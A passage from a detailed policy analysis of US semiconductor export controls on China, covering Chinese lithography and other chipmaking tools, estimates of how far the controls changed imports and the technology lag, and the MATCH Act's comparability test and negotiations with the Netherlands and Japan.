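| Yuliangsheng: mass production of immersion DUV | As early as 2027 | Early, if a run of about five machines counts |
| Roadmap: domestic production of EUV | Before 2030 | Open; no report of a working chip |

China's toolmakers have a better record outside lithography, but not as good as some accounts suggest. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* treats the 35% domestic share for 2025 as beating a *Made in China 2025* target of 30%. But the 30% in the roadmap applies to equipment for 20–14 nm production, while the 35% covers all equipment. CSIS thinks the recent gains were probably at older nodes, so comparing the two percentages doesn't show whether China met the target.

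China has also missed targets outside chipmaking tools. USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, found that the country missed its *Made in China 2025* goals in markets dominated by a few strong incumbents. Lithography fits that description better than any other type of tool. But the immersion deadline slipped by only a year and a half, and Aishengna began production a year before the date reported for Yuliangsheng. The past record is a good reason to doubt the 2028 ambition for EUV, but a weaker reason to think Chinese immersion machines will remain permanently out of reach.

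The later end of UBS's forecast range looks more likely, because high-volume production in 2028 would require Aishengna to solve its supply problems and satisfy its customers within two years of building its first machines. UBS's milestone is also open to interpretation. China could technically meet it by building dozens of scanners while fabs continued to use ASML's machines for their most demanding layers.

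### Why one national figure misleads

The differences between tools are larger than the disagreement over any single estimate. In 2024, Chinese companies held 69% of the world market for testers of simple chips but only 5% for testers of more complex systems-on-chip. They had about 10% of the market for physical vapour deposition tools and less than 1% for atomic layer deposition, which matters most at advanced nodes. Even in i-line lithography, an older technology than DUV, SMEE had only 4% of the market.

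A high share can also reflect an acquisition. In 2024, Chinese-owned companies had 35% of the market for dry stripping tools, tied with Japan for first place. But the leading supplier was Mattson, which Beijing E-Town bought, and Naura had only 7%. The category is also small, at about $300 million, compared with $18.5 billion for dry etch tools.

The lag in years varies just as much. AMEC's 5 nm etcher has entered validation at TSMC, according to TrendForce. TSMC began 5 nm production in 2020, so if the tool passes, AMEC may be six years behind or less in that application. The comparisons with ASML in 2004 and 2007 put Chinese lithography about 20 years behind. Averaging the two figures would give 13 years, which is too long for etching and too short for lithography.

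An average across tool types can help foreign toolmakers estimate how much business they might lose. It is a poor measure of whether Chinese fabs could manage without foreign tools, because a production line needs every type. If the domestic share of spending doubled to 46% with no improvement in Chinese lithography tools, the fabs would still need foreign scanners.

The size of the lag also depends on the type of chip. YMTC bought about half of its equipment from American suppliers before the 2022 controls and is now moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce. YMTC's flash memory relies heavily on etching and deposition, where Chinese toolmakers are strongest. SMIC's most advanced logic chips need far more precise lithography, so YMTC's progress is weak evidence that SMIC could do the same.

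## Testing whether export controls changed imports or the lag

YMTC began replacing American technology in 2019, when no significant US controls applied to it. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on the project full time, according to a Nikkei report cited by CSIS. The company lost its American suppliers in 2022, but its move towards Chinese tools can't all be attributed to that year's export controls. To measure what those controls changed, we would need to know how far the project would have got without them.

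effect of controls = what happened − what would have happened without controls

Nobody can observe what China would have imported without export controls, which economists call the counterfactual. By Silverado's count, China imported $51.1 billion of tools in 2025. The customs data would be the same whether the controls had cut imports by about $9 billion, from $60 billion, or raised them by about $6 billion, from $45 billion.

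### Why the same figures support both sides

US policy has long allowed sales of older equipment to China, as a government review stated explicitly in 2002, so record imports don't necessarily mean the controls failed. Controls that work as intended can raise imports for a while, because fabs buy permitted tools instead and place orders early in case the rules tighten. Imports should then fall once the fabs have enough tools. They did fall in early 2026, but tighter licensing or competition from Chinese toolmakers could also have caused that.

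Chinese toolmakers' rising market share is just as ambiguous. Yole Group estimates that their share of spending in China rose from 8% in 2021 to 23% in 2025. The controls may have pushed fabs towards local suppliers, or China's industrial policy may have been doing that already.

The effects of the controls and of Chinese policy are also hard to separate. If Chinese authorities adopted their 50% local-purchase rule because of the controls, the extra sales are partly an effect of the controls. A study that subtracted the influence of Chinese policy would then subtract part of the effect it was trying to measure.

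According to the Washington think tank CEPA, Beijing pointed to Huawei's phones with advanced Chinese-made chips as early evidence that China was out-innovating the controls, while US officials and experts saw the same phones as evidence that the controls were working. Neither side can tell from the phones what SMIC could have made by then with free access to tools.

### Was China already replacing foreign tools?

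Gregory Allen argues in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* that China's drive for self-sufficiency came before the controls. A 2006 government plan called for self-sufficiency in chip technology, and the 2015 roadmap set deadlines for individual tools. AMEC also received an investment from the state chip fund in 2015, and Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the main US rule.

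Allen also collected figures on research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers. Their spending grew extremely fast after 2015 and somewhat more slowly after 2021. If the October 2022 rule had set off a boom in Chinese toolmaking, that growth should have sped up.

Allen offers two explanations for the slowdown. The controls of 2018 to 2020 may have increased China's demand for domestic tools while leaving its toolmakers access to foreign parts and advice, which the controls of 2022 and 2023 then cut off. Or Chinese fabs may have stockpiled so many foreign tools that they temporarily needed fewer Chinese ones. He acknowledges that he can't tell from the data which is right. The data also leave out SMEE and Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, so growth in the whole industry may not have slowed.

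Foreign toolmakers' accounts support a different part of his argument. The combined China revenue of Applied, Lam and KLA grew faster each year from 2016 to 2024 than their revenue elsewhere, although the 2024 figure was an estimate. This is good evidence that the controls had not yet driven American companies out of the Chinese market. The evidence has weakened since then, because Applied's and Lam's combined China revenue fell 10% in fiscal 2025. The accounts also do not show how much more the companies would have sold without controls.

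Allen disputes critics' common assumption that China would have stayed dependent on foreign tools if the United States had kept selling them. He points out that China came to dominate both solar cells and the machines that make them, although the United States never restricted that equipment. Tesla's Shanghai factory now gets more than 95% of its parts from suppliers in China. These cases show that open trade doesn't guarantee dependence, but chipmaking tools are much harder to make, and Allen warns against relying on such comparisons.

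YMTC is a harder case for Allen's argument. The company acted out of fear of future controls, a year after the United States had cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American chips. An analyst who measures the effect of controls only from October 2022 would treat YMTC's project as something China was doing anyway, even though earlier US policy had helped prompt it. Allen accepts that the controls made China more determined to replace foreign tools, but he argues that determination alone doesn't produce a working scanner.

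### Did the controls help China remove its dependencies?

Toolmakers and other critics of the controls think this determination matters more than Allen allows. A fab that can freely buy the best foreign tools has little reason to test an inferior Chinese one, and without those tests Chinese toolmakers improve slowly. CSIS has published this view too. Its *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls have "clearly accelerated" China's long-standing drive for self-reliance.

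*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) summarises a 2024 CSIS paper by Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch that describes two ways Chinese companies can respond to export controls. They can "design out" American products by finding substitutes, as YMTC is trying to do. Or they can "design around" a restriction by changing their own product, as Huawei did when it built an AI chip with slower memory.

In September 2026, news reports presented a Morgan Stanley analysis as new evidence for the substitution argument. The bank examined 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's technology-focused Star Market between 2022 and 2026. TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* gives the main results.

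| Companies listing on the Star Market | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Working on a "chokepoint", where China depends on foreign technology | Under 10% | About 20% |
| Contributing to self-sufficiency more broadly | 41% | About 60% |

Nineteen of the 21 chokepoint companies in 2026 were closely tied to the chip supply chain. This fits the substitution argument, because US restrictions focus on chips. But chips were a priority of Chinese industrial policy long before the controls.

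The analysis has no comparison group, such as companies that replace foreign products the United States never restricted. It also begins in the year of the main US rule, so it can't show whether the share of chokepoint companies was already rising. Regulators influence which companies can list, and many companies that listed in 2026 must have started work years earlier. The reported numbers also seem odd, because if 21 companies were a fifth of the 2026 listings, about 105 of the 229 companies listed in that one year.

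TechRadar suggests that China may no longer need American hardware even if the restrictions end, but a count of stock market listings can't support that. The three largest US toolmakers also received nearly $19 billion in revenue from Chinese customers in fiscal 2025.

Evidence from other industries favours Allen's explanation. Rhodium Group's *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* finds that the results of *Made in China 2025* closely matched its original goals, including lower dependence on imports. The plan covered ten technologies, many of which faced much weaker foreign restrictions than chips. We would therefore expect Chinese toolmaking to have grown under the policy alone, though the controls may have added to that growth.

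### Comparing restricted tools with other trade

Researchers can estimate what trade would have been without the controls by looking at similar trade that the controls did not affect. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research service, does this for exports to China. It compares products that US rules targeted with products they did not, China with other destinations, and the months before the rules with the months after. The invented numbers below show how this works.

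| Exports | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted tools to China | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |
| Targeted tools to other countries | 100 | 90 | 0.9 |
| Other chip-related goods to China | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Other chip-related goods to other countries | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |

Exports of targeted tools to China changed by a factor of 1.5, and exports of the same tools elsewhere by a factor of 0.9, a ratio of 1.67. For the other goods, the factors were 1.2 and 1.0, a ratio of 1.2. Dividing 1.67 by 1.2 gives 1.39, so the estimated effect is a 39% rise.

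The study used monthly exports from seven economies between January 2017 and August 2024. It covered 32 customs codes for chips, wafers and equipment. Seventeen of the codes were for equipment, and the US rules of October 2022 and November 2023 targeted five of those 17. The study left out Entity List additions because they apply only to named companies.

| Exporter | Estimated effect on exports of targeted tools to China |
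|---|---|
| United States | No clear effect (95% range: −5% to +49%) |
| The other six economies together | +66% |
| European Union | +139% |
| Singapore | +94% |
| Japan | +65% |
| Taiwan | −38% |

The 66% increase equals about $11.5 billion a year above the average before the rules. It took about eight months to build up. The November 2023 rule had a larger estimated effect (74%) than the October 2022 rule (28%). Exports of targeted and other goods followed similar paths before the rules, which makes the comparison more credible.

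These results fit the view that foreign companies filled the gap left by American ones and that Chinese fabs bought early. They are weaker evidence that the controls caused the whole increase, because China may have wanted more of these tools anyway, for example for its programme of new fabs. Bonnet and colleagues could not fully rule this out, because controlling for China's monthly demand for each product would also have removed the effect of the rules. When they controlled for changes in demand across broader product groups, the estimate fell from 66% to 37%.

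Weak demand outside China could also inflate the estimate, because any fall in exports to other countries, whatever its cause, raises the estimated effect on exports to China. Some toolmakers said they had offset weak demand elsewhere with sales to China.

Some of Singapore's 94% may come from American companies with factories there. The five targeted codes cover both restricted and permitted tools, so steady US exports do not show that restricted American tools kept reaching China.

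The data end in August 2024, near the peak of China's buying. If fabs were buying tools years ahead of need, some of the increase should later reverse. The fall in China's imports in early 2026 is consistent with such a reversal, so the 66% estimate is probably a poor guide to the long-run effect.

Bonnet and colleagues found no large or lasting fall in China's share of world chip production either. They say that measuring the effect on China's technology would require production data by process node, which they did not have.

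### Effects on companies and patents

Better evidence for the substitution argument comes from a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of certain goods with both civilian and military uses. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared these goods with similar ones that fell just outside the rule. Chinese companies that relied on the restricted goods sharply reduced their imports of them. Their research spending rose by 49%, their patenting by 41% and their number of active inventors by 30%.

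This is a strong design because the restricted and excluded goods were similar. But the finding may not apply to chipmaking tools, which are harder to copy than most goods. More research also may not shorten the lag. A company could file 41% more patents and still fall further behind if losing foreign machines slowed it more than the extra research helped.

Recent studies of the Entity List give mixed results. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) found that listing a Chinese company significantly reduced its revenue, employment and assets. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* found that listed companies produced more innovations. It also found gains among their Chinese competitors and suppliers, led by state-owned companies. The two findings are compatible, because a company can shrink and still file more patents. However, studies conflict on whether listed companies' patents rose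 or fell.

BIS lists companies that are important or advancing quickly rather than choosing them at random, and no unlisted company is similar enough to Huawei to serve as a comparison. State-owned companies play a prominent role, which suggests that government support may explain some of the gains.

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of the US–China Trade War on Chinese Innovation*, found that greater exposure to US tariffs lowered Chinese patent filings. Those tariffs began in 2018, when the United States was also adding many Chinese companies to the Entity List, so a patent study that ignores the tariffs could attribute their effects to export controls.

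The movement of American technology into China is easier to measure. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compared patent filings in fields affected by US restrictions with filings in other fields. American applications in China fell by 12 to 40% relative to those in unaffected fields, while applications from other foreign countries did not fall significantly. American companies may therefore have withdrawn technology that companies from other countries continued to bring in.

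Studies of the cost to American companies reach different results depending on what they measure. Crosignani and colleagues, as summarised by Bonnet and colleagues, found that profitability, stock market value and employment fell at US suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to controls. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, which studied thirty companies, found no effect on innovation. These findings can both be right, since a company can protect its research budget while its profits fall. The Asia Society has warned that the controls will "cripple" US toolmakers, but the toolmakers' China revenue through fiscal 2025 does not show that happening.

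### Has the lag grown?

The most direct claim about the lag is McGuire's testimony that SMIC is less advanced than it would have been with unrestricted access to tools. McGuire does not estimate the difference, so the table gives a rough estimate. It assumes that SMIC would have stayed four years behind TSMC without controls, because SMIC began 14 nm production in 2019, about four years after TSMC reached the comparable 16 nm node.

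| Node | Expected SMIC date | What happened | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | April 2022 | Shipping by mid-2022 at the latest | A few months at most |
| 5 nm | Second quarter of 2024 | No chip in a product by December 2026 | About 2.5 years so far |

On this assumption, the controls had little effect at 7 nm but have delayed SMIC by at least 2.5 years at 5 nm. This makes technical sense because EUV matters much more at 5 nm than at 7 nm.

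The result depends heavily on the four-year assumption. SMIC might have fallen further behind even without the controls. GlobalFoundries gave up on 7 nm in 2018 and UMC stopped at 14 nm, even though both could buy EUV machines. But SMIC had strong state support and was waiting for an EUV machine when the Dutch government withheld the licence in 2019. If SMIC would have been catching up by now without the controls, they have delayed it by more than 2.5 years.

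Comparing advanced nodes with older ones is another partial test. If the controls work, China should have done worse at the advanced nodes they target, and it has. MERICS, a German research institute, puts China's share of the world's front-end chipmaking capacity at about 30%, while SMIC still depends on costly multiple patterning for its best chips. An analyst quoted by the trade publication Electronics360 found that equipment controls had hindered wafer manufacturing and advanced packaging, while China gained a strong position in several other fields.

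Advanced chips are harder to make even without controls, so China would probably have done better at older nodes anyway. The controls may also have pushed money and engineers into older production, which would widen the difference between older and advanced production without measuring how much advanced capacity China lost. Some tools bought for older production also work at advanced nodes, which makes the difference look smaller.

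Growth rates can also give a different impression from capacity levels. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below to grow by a third in 2026, which is fast for a restricted technology but from a small base.

The case that controls have held China back is therefore most convincing at 5 nm, where China's lack of EUV machines is a known obstacle. The added effect of the rules since October 2022 is much harder to determine, because the EUV restriction came earlier. A delay at 5 nm also doesn't show how long the US lead will last. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls can slow China but can't secure lasting US leadership without sustained investment in American innovation.

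### What the estimators stand to gain

Most people who estimate the effects of controls have a stake in the answer. McGuire, for example, worked on technology controls at the White House and State Department and now wants to extend them. He concludes that the existing controls are effective enough to keep but have enough gaps to justify new ones, which is also the conclusion that best supports his case.

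American toolmakers lose sales under the controls, so they benefit from evidence that China is replacing their tools or buying them from foreign rivals. But evidence that Japanese and Dutch companies are taking American companies' business could support either loosening US rules or pressing allies to tighten theirs. Bonnet and colleagues favour more coordination between governments, while Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, wants as few semiconductor controls as possible. Long's estimate that US companies could lose $77 billion of semiconductor sales in the first year comes from a model of complete decoupling from China, so it does not measure the effect of the current controls.

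A toolmaker can also have reasons to give either a longer or a shorter estimate of the lag. ASML's chief executive has said that China is 10 to 15 years from making machines as good as ASML's best. An estimate that long reassures investors who worry about Chinese competition, but it weakens the argument that controls will soon create a strong Chinese rival.

Chinese toolmakers and their investors have reason to make substitution look fast, because that attracts capital and state support. Morgan Stanley, an investment bank, benefits commercially when investors pay attention to new listings. The estimates may still be right, and some can be checked against data from people with different interests. For example, McGuire claims that allied companies filled gaps left by American ones. The toolmakers' own sales records show that ASML and Tokyo Electron depended more than American companies on customers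 that were already restricted, and Bonnet and colleagues found a similar shift in public trade data.

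## How the estimates enter export control decisions

In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. Under the bill, a company's legal right to sell a tool in China would depend partly on how far Chinese toolmakers lag, specifically on whether they already make a comparable tool. In the same debate, lawmakers cite import and sales figures when choosing which buyers to restrict, and toolmakers cite them to show what restrictions would cost.

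### The MATCH Act and the defence bill

Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the bill on 2 April, and a bipartisan group of senators followed six days later, according to The Next Web. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April. In June Baumgartner offered a revised version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress almost always passes the defence bill, so lawmakers attach unrelated measures to it.

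The negotiated defence bill for fiscal 2027 includes the MATCH Act, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). On the morning of 8 December, before the text was released, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego considered the Act too broad and thought it might slip to the next year. The House print, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is time-stamped 5:30 p.m. that day, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated language on the same date.

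As of 8 December 2026, the Act was in the negotiated bill but not yet law, and the House could vote on the bill that week. McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that negotiators had softened the Act, but it would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can buy now. The April and June wordings discussed below are a guide to how the test works, but the final wording may differ.

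### A legal test of the lag

The US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), as introduced, would apply to equipment and components that no country of concern "produces in high volume and with capabilities comparable to" those of the global market leader's product. The countries of concern include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The head of BIS and the Secretary of State would decide whether an item meets this test, in coordination with the Energy and Defense Departments.

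A tool is exempt from control only if a country of concern meets both conditions. The foreign version is still covered if Chinese companies make the tool in large numbers but it performs poorly, or if they have built only a few excellent machines. The bill does not define "high volume" or "comparable", so the agencies would have to choose a milestone, as anyone estimating a lag does.

China's immersion DUV lithography machines clearly fail both conditions, because China makes only a handful a year and they are reportedly far from matching ASML's. Whatever the result of the test, the original bill covers all immersion DUV machines by name, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", which would end the distinction between ASML's newer models and the NXT:1980i.

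AMEC's dry etchers are harder to classify. Chinese companies sold about a tenth of the world's etch and clean tools in 2025, which would count as high volume on most readings. One AMEC etcher has entered validation at TSMC for 5 nm production. But Lam sells many kinds of etcher for different steps in a fab, and AMEC might match it at one step and trail badly at another, such as cutting the deep, narrow holes in flash memory. If the agencies treated all dry etchers as one product, they would compare Chinese etchers with Lam's best machine, and the Chinese etchers would probably fail. Some might pass if the agencies judged each application separately, and Lam could then keep selling the equivalent tools to fabs that face no other restriction.

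The original bill also favours control in doubtful cases. It covers equipment under three US export control numbers unless the agencies decide otherwise. BIS created one of these numbers, 3B993, in December 2024 for many node-agnostic tools. An agency that could not tell whether a Chinese etcher was comparable to a foreign one would therefore have to leave the foreign one under control.

Later versions changed the test and the timetable. The table compares the original with the substitute Baumgartner offered in committee (US House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026) and his June amendment (US House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

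| | As introduced | Committee substitute, April | Defence bill amendment, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for Chinese tools | Global market leader's product | Global market leader's product | Products sold by the US and allied supplier countries |
| First list of tools due | 60 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days |
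| Licence applications | Denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

The June change could matter a great deal for lithography. ASML leads the market in immersion machines, but Nikon sells them too. A Chinese scanner that matched Nikon's but not ASML's would fail the April test, but it might pass under the June wording if the agencies compared it with any allied product rather than the best one.

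Another problem is that the original definition is based on what China could produce on the date the Act became law, although the agencies would have to review their list every year. Under a literal reading, a tool that Chinese companies could produce by 2029 would stay under control because they could not produce it in 2026. The Act would expire after five years, which limits the damage from an outdated finding.

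The April and June versions would also require the agencies to explain how they judged comparability and give the analysis behind each finding. Both versions name possible chokepoint components, including deep ultraviolet light sources, optics and electrostatic chucks, which hold the wafer in place. If the agencies left an item off the list, they would have to certify that the government has no information indicating that it qualifies. This standard is hard to meet when the evidence conflicts, because a single credible report that a Chinese tool performs badly could prevent the certification.

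Outsiders might not be able to check the result, because the committee substitute allows a classified annex and the June amendment also lets the agencies submit several of the later reports and certifications in confidence. Secrecy would help the agencies use data that toolmakers won't publish, including shipments by customer. But nobody outside government could tell whether the agencies had measured Chinese toolmakers' share by number of machines (35%) or by spending (23%).

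### How the existing procedure differs

Under Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations, the US Commerce Department can lift an export control if it finds "foreign availability", meaning that a country can actually obtain an item of comparable quality from a non-US source in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective. The President can still keep the control on national security grounds and try to persuade the other supplier's government to cut off the supply.

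SEMI, which represents toolmakers, asked the Commerce Department to assess whether plasma dry etchers comparable to the controlled American ones were available from China. In 2015 the department found that AMEC was making them. It then dropped the control, which helps explain why the US list did not cover etchers in 2020.

| | Foreign availability | MATCH Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Whose production counts | Any non-US supplier's | Only that of countries of concern |
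| Quality | Comparable to the controlled item | Comparable to the market leader's product |
| Quantity | Enough to make the control ineffective | "High volume" |
| If the tool passes | Commerce can lift the control | The general test does not cover the tool |

The two tests can give opposite results for the same tool. Suppose that Lam and Tokyo Electron sell equivalent etchers, China makes nothing similar, and Japan allows Tokyo Electron to sell to China. Chinese fabs could then buy from Tokyo Electron, which would make an American control ineffective. Under the older procedure, this counts as foreign availability and is a reason to stop controlling the American tool. Under the MATCH test, the etcher is still covered because Japan is not a country of concern. Japanese supply is then a gap to be closed through diplomacy under the Act.

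The tests also differ on quantity. If the 25 immersion scanners that Aishengna planned for 2026 and 2027 worked as well as ASML's, they could cover SMIC's estimated capacity at 7 nm and below, which might make a control on advanced production ineffective. But 25 scanners over two years would be hard to call high volume compared with ASML's 130 a year. The foreign availability standard would be more useful to a government that cares mainly about a small number of military or AI chips, and a volume standard to one that cares about the whole industry.

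### Restricting the country or the buyer

The House Select Committee on the CCP based its case for country-wide controls on its own sales data. The table combines the committee's two counts of sales to restricted customers. Combining them requires assuming that the broader count's 45% share, which covers four companies from 2022 to 2024, also held for all five companies in 2024.

| 2024 sales to China by the five toolmakers | Approximate value |
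|---|---|
| To customers already restricted at the time | $5 billion |
| To customers restricted later, by February 2025 | $12 billion |
| To all other customers | $21 billion |

The $12 billion is the best argument for the committee's recommendation. By the time a company appeared on a list, it had often already bought much of what it needed. A country-wide control would have stopped those purchases without anyone having to identify the buyer first.

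The best argument against a countrywide control on node-agnostic tools is that $21 billion in sales went to customers on none of the three US lists the committee used, including foreign-owned fabs and Chinese makers of ordinary chips. Washington may later restrict some of these buyers, but the sales data don't show how many, or how much of the $12 billion went to advanced production. A countrywide control would therefore stop many less important sales along with some that matter a great deal.

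The case for country-wide control is stronger for immersion scanners than for most tools, because SMIC's advanced lines need few scanners, which makes them easier to acquire unnoticed. A fab that needs hundreds of cleaning tools would find it harder to hide the purchases, and Chinese companies could supply many of those tools anyway.

In April 2026 the committee's second report, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, recommended passing the MATCH Act, according to the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*. The Act uses both approaches. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* describes two independent mechanisms, one banning chokepoint tools for every buyer in China and the other restricting SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT, YMTC and their affiliates. Lawmakers later removed the first mechanism's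 blanket ban on cryogenic etch tools, which cut very deep holes at low temperatures.

The second mechanism covers much more than an ordinary listing. In the original bill, a facility is covered if a named company has ever owned or controlled it, if the two share an owner, or if it manufactures at the company's direction. Joint ventures and research agreements count too. The bill also covers all Chinese toolmakers, which would lose access to foreign components. Existing fabs owned by companies based outside the countries of concern, such as Samsung's in Xi'an, would keep their access as long as their ownership didn't change.

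This broad definition is a response to the networks around Huawei. The affiliates rule that BIS issued in September 2025 is narrower because it covers only companies owned by a listed parent. BIS listed PXW in 2022, but the rule would not automatically cover its sister companies SwaySure and PST, because PXW does not own them. The rule would cover them only if BIS listed the parent they share with PXW. The MATCH Act's common-ownership clause covers such companies directly.

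BIS suspended the affiliates rule until 9 November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China. The rule then applies again unless BIS renews the suspension. That possibility is one reason supporters of export controls want to write them into statute, which an administration can't set aside in trade talks as easily as a rule.

Broader restrictions also require toolmakers to know more about their customers. A toolmaker can check a customer against a list of names, but it can't easily establish whether a fab once had a research agreement with a Huawei affiliate. Cautious companies might refuse permitted sales to avoid the risk, and forecasts that count only the sales the Act forbids would leave out those lost sales.

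### What the controls would cost toolmakers

Forecasts of lost sales have a poor record, partly because they are hard to test. In 2022 Rhodium Group estimated that American companies would lose $1.4 to $5.2 billion in revenue because of US controls. The top of that range is almost four times the bottom, so the estimate could support either a mild warning or a serious one.

Sales then rose, and the three largest American toolmakers took in about $20.6 billion in China in 2024. A company can lose sales to controls while its total grows, so this doesn't prove Rhodium Group wrong. If the three would have earned $24 billion without controls, they lost $3.4 billion, which is within the range. But they lost nothing that year if Chinese stockpiling ahead of new rules added more to their sales than the rules took away.

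The first clear fall came in fiscal 2025, when Applied's and Lam's combined China revenue dropped by about $1.7 billion. The drop is also within Rhodium Group's range, but tariffs, competition from Chinese toolmakers and the end of stockpiling may all have contributed to it.

Forecasts for narrower rules are easier to make. In October 2025 Applied Materials told investors that the affiliates rule would reduce its fiscal 2026 revenue by about $600 million. Applied knew which customers the rule would cover and what they had on order, so it didn't need to model the whole market. BIS suspended the rule the following month, before anyone could compare the forecast with the result.

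The most prominent figure for the MATCH Act concerns ASML. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), drawing on the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. That appears to be all of ASML's sales in China, which account for about a fifth of its revenue in 2026. If so, its worldwide revenue would be about $45 billion, nearly 50% more than in 2024, which is plausible in a boom year.

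ASML would lose the full $9 billion only if it could no longer sell or service anything in China. Under the original bill, it could still sell older dry lithography machines to fabs outside the named networks if the chokepoint test did not cover those machines, and it could still supply existing foreign-owned fabs. The loss from services is also uncertain. Services would make up about $2 billion of the $9 billion if their share in China matched ASML's worldwide share. The original bill would deny licences to service tools at covered facilities. The April and June versions mainly call for a licence requirement, though a reporting clause in both implies that the agencies should presume denial.

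The estimated cost of the Act also depends on the base year. Starting from ASML's 2024 sales in China, about $11 billion, would add $2 billion to the apparent cost of the Act, which had not yet passed. A fair estimate would start from what ASML would sell there in 2027 and later without the Act. Those sales might be lower still after China's heavy buying of scanners in 2024 and 2025.

Based on fiscal 2025 figures, the American companies could lose at most $18.8 billion a year, their total revenue from China. The likely loss is well below that, because the total includes sales to foreign-owned fabs and to Chinese fabs that could still buy tools outside the chokepoint list. It also includes services.

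| Estimate | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group, 2022 | $1.4–5.2 billion | Lost US revenue, as forecast |
| Applied, October 2025 | About $0.6 billion | One company's loss from the affiliates rule in fiscal 2026 |
| ASML, 2026 | Up to $9 billion | Probably all of its China sales |
| Applied, Lam and KLA | At most $18.8 billion | All of their China revenue in fiscal 2025 |

These amounts should not be added together because they cover different years and rules. The last two are also measures of the companies' business in China, which is larger than what any one control would take away.

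### Bargaining with allies

American controls work poorly if Dutch and Japanese companies can fill the orders, so the Act is largely a timetable for negotiations. The original version would give the US government 60 days to list the chokepoint tools and 90 days to brief Congress on diplomacy. At 150 days, the government would have to certify that all the allied supplier countries had adopted equivalent controls, or name those that hadn't. It would then extend US controls to tools exported by the countries it named.

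The bill would let the US government control foreign tools that contain any controlled US content, or chips designed or made with US technology. Nearly every modern tool contains such chips. The government could also restrict essential components. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes light sources for the company's DUV machines, so Washington wouldn't need a new legal theory to put pressure on ASML. Once an ally adopted matching controls, the agencies could lift the US controls on its exports, but they would have to restore them if the ally later relaxed its policy.

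American toolmakers have an interest in this part of the Act because equal rules would take more business with already restricted customers from ASML and Tokyo Electron, which have depended on those customers more than the American companies have. The April and June texts also forbid any use of the waiver that would harm US companies' technological lead over allied ones.

The Dutch government objects mainly on principle. It told Politico that the US MATCH Act's reach over ASML was unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026) gives its two grounds as sovereignty and economic risk. In late November, *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (The Hague Insider, 2026) reported that the Dutch parliament backed the government's position. Trade minister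 Sjoerd Sjoerdsma planned talks in Washington on 9 and 10 December. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, likewise insisted that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

Estimates of the technology lag can't settle an argument about sovereignty, but ASML objects on different grounds. According to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), which relays a DIGITIMES report, ASML argues that a blockade would defeat its purpose by speeding up China's own toolmaking. That claim depends on how many years sooner China would build a scanner as good as ASML's without access to foreign machines, which studies of past restrictions don't show.

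Japan, China's largest source of tools, has at least as much trade at stake. IO+ names Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron among the companies that the Act could affect. An agreement with Japan would also have to cover many more companies and types of tool than one with the Netherlands.

The deadline also gives Chinese fabs time to buy equipment while the governments negotiate. The table assumes that Congress enacts the bill on 31 December 2026 and that fabs keep receiving NXT:1980i scanners at the estimated 2024–2025 rate of 179 over two years.

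| Time allowed | Date | Scanners delivered in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| 150 days | 30 May 2027 | 37 |
| 240 days | 28 August 2027 | 59 |
| 240 days plus 60 | 27 October 2027 | 74 |

Moving the deadline from 150 to 240 days would let in about 22 more machines. If they all went to 7 nm production, that would be about as many as SMIC needs for its entire estimated advanced capacity. The number let in could be lower, since China's lithography imports fell sharply in early 2026, or higher if fabs rushed to buy. The drafters saw the risk of a rush, and every version requires the government to report its steps to prevent stockpiling before it can extend the deadline.

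A longer deadline would also give the Netherlands and Japan time to change their own rules. Controls they adopt voluntarily are easier to enforce than American claims of jurisdiction over Dutch goods. Whether the extra 90 days are worth 22 scanners depends on how likely the two countries are to agree.

### If the lag is two years or eight

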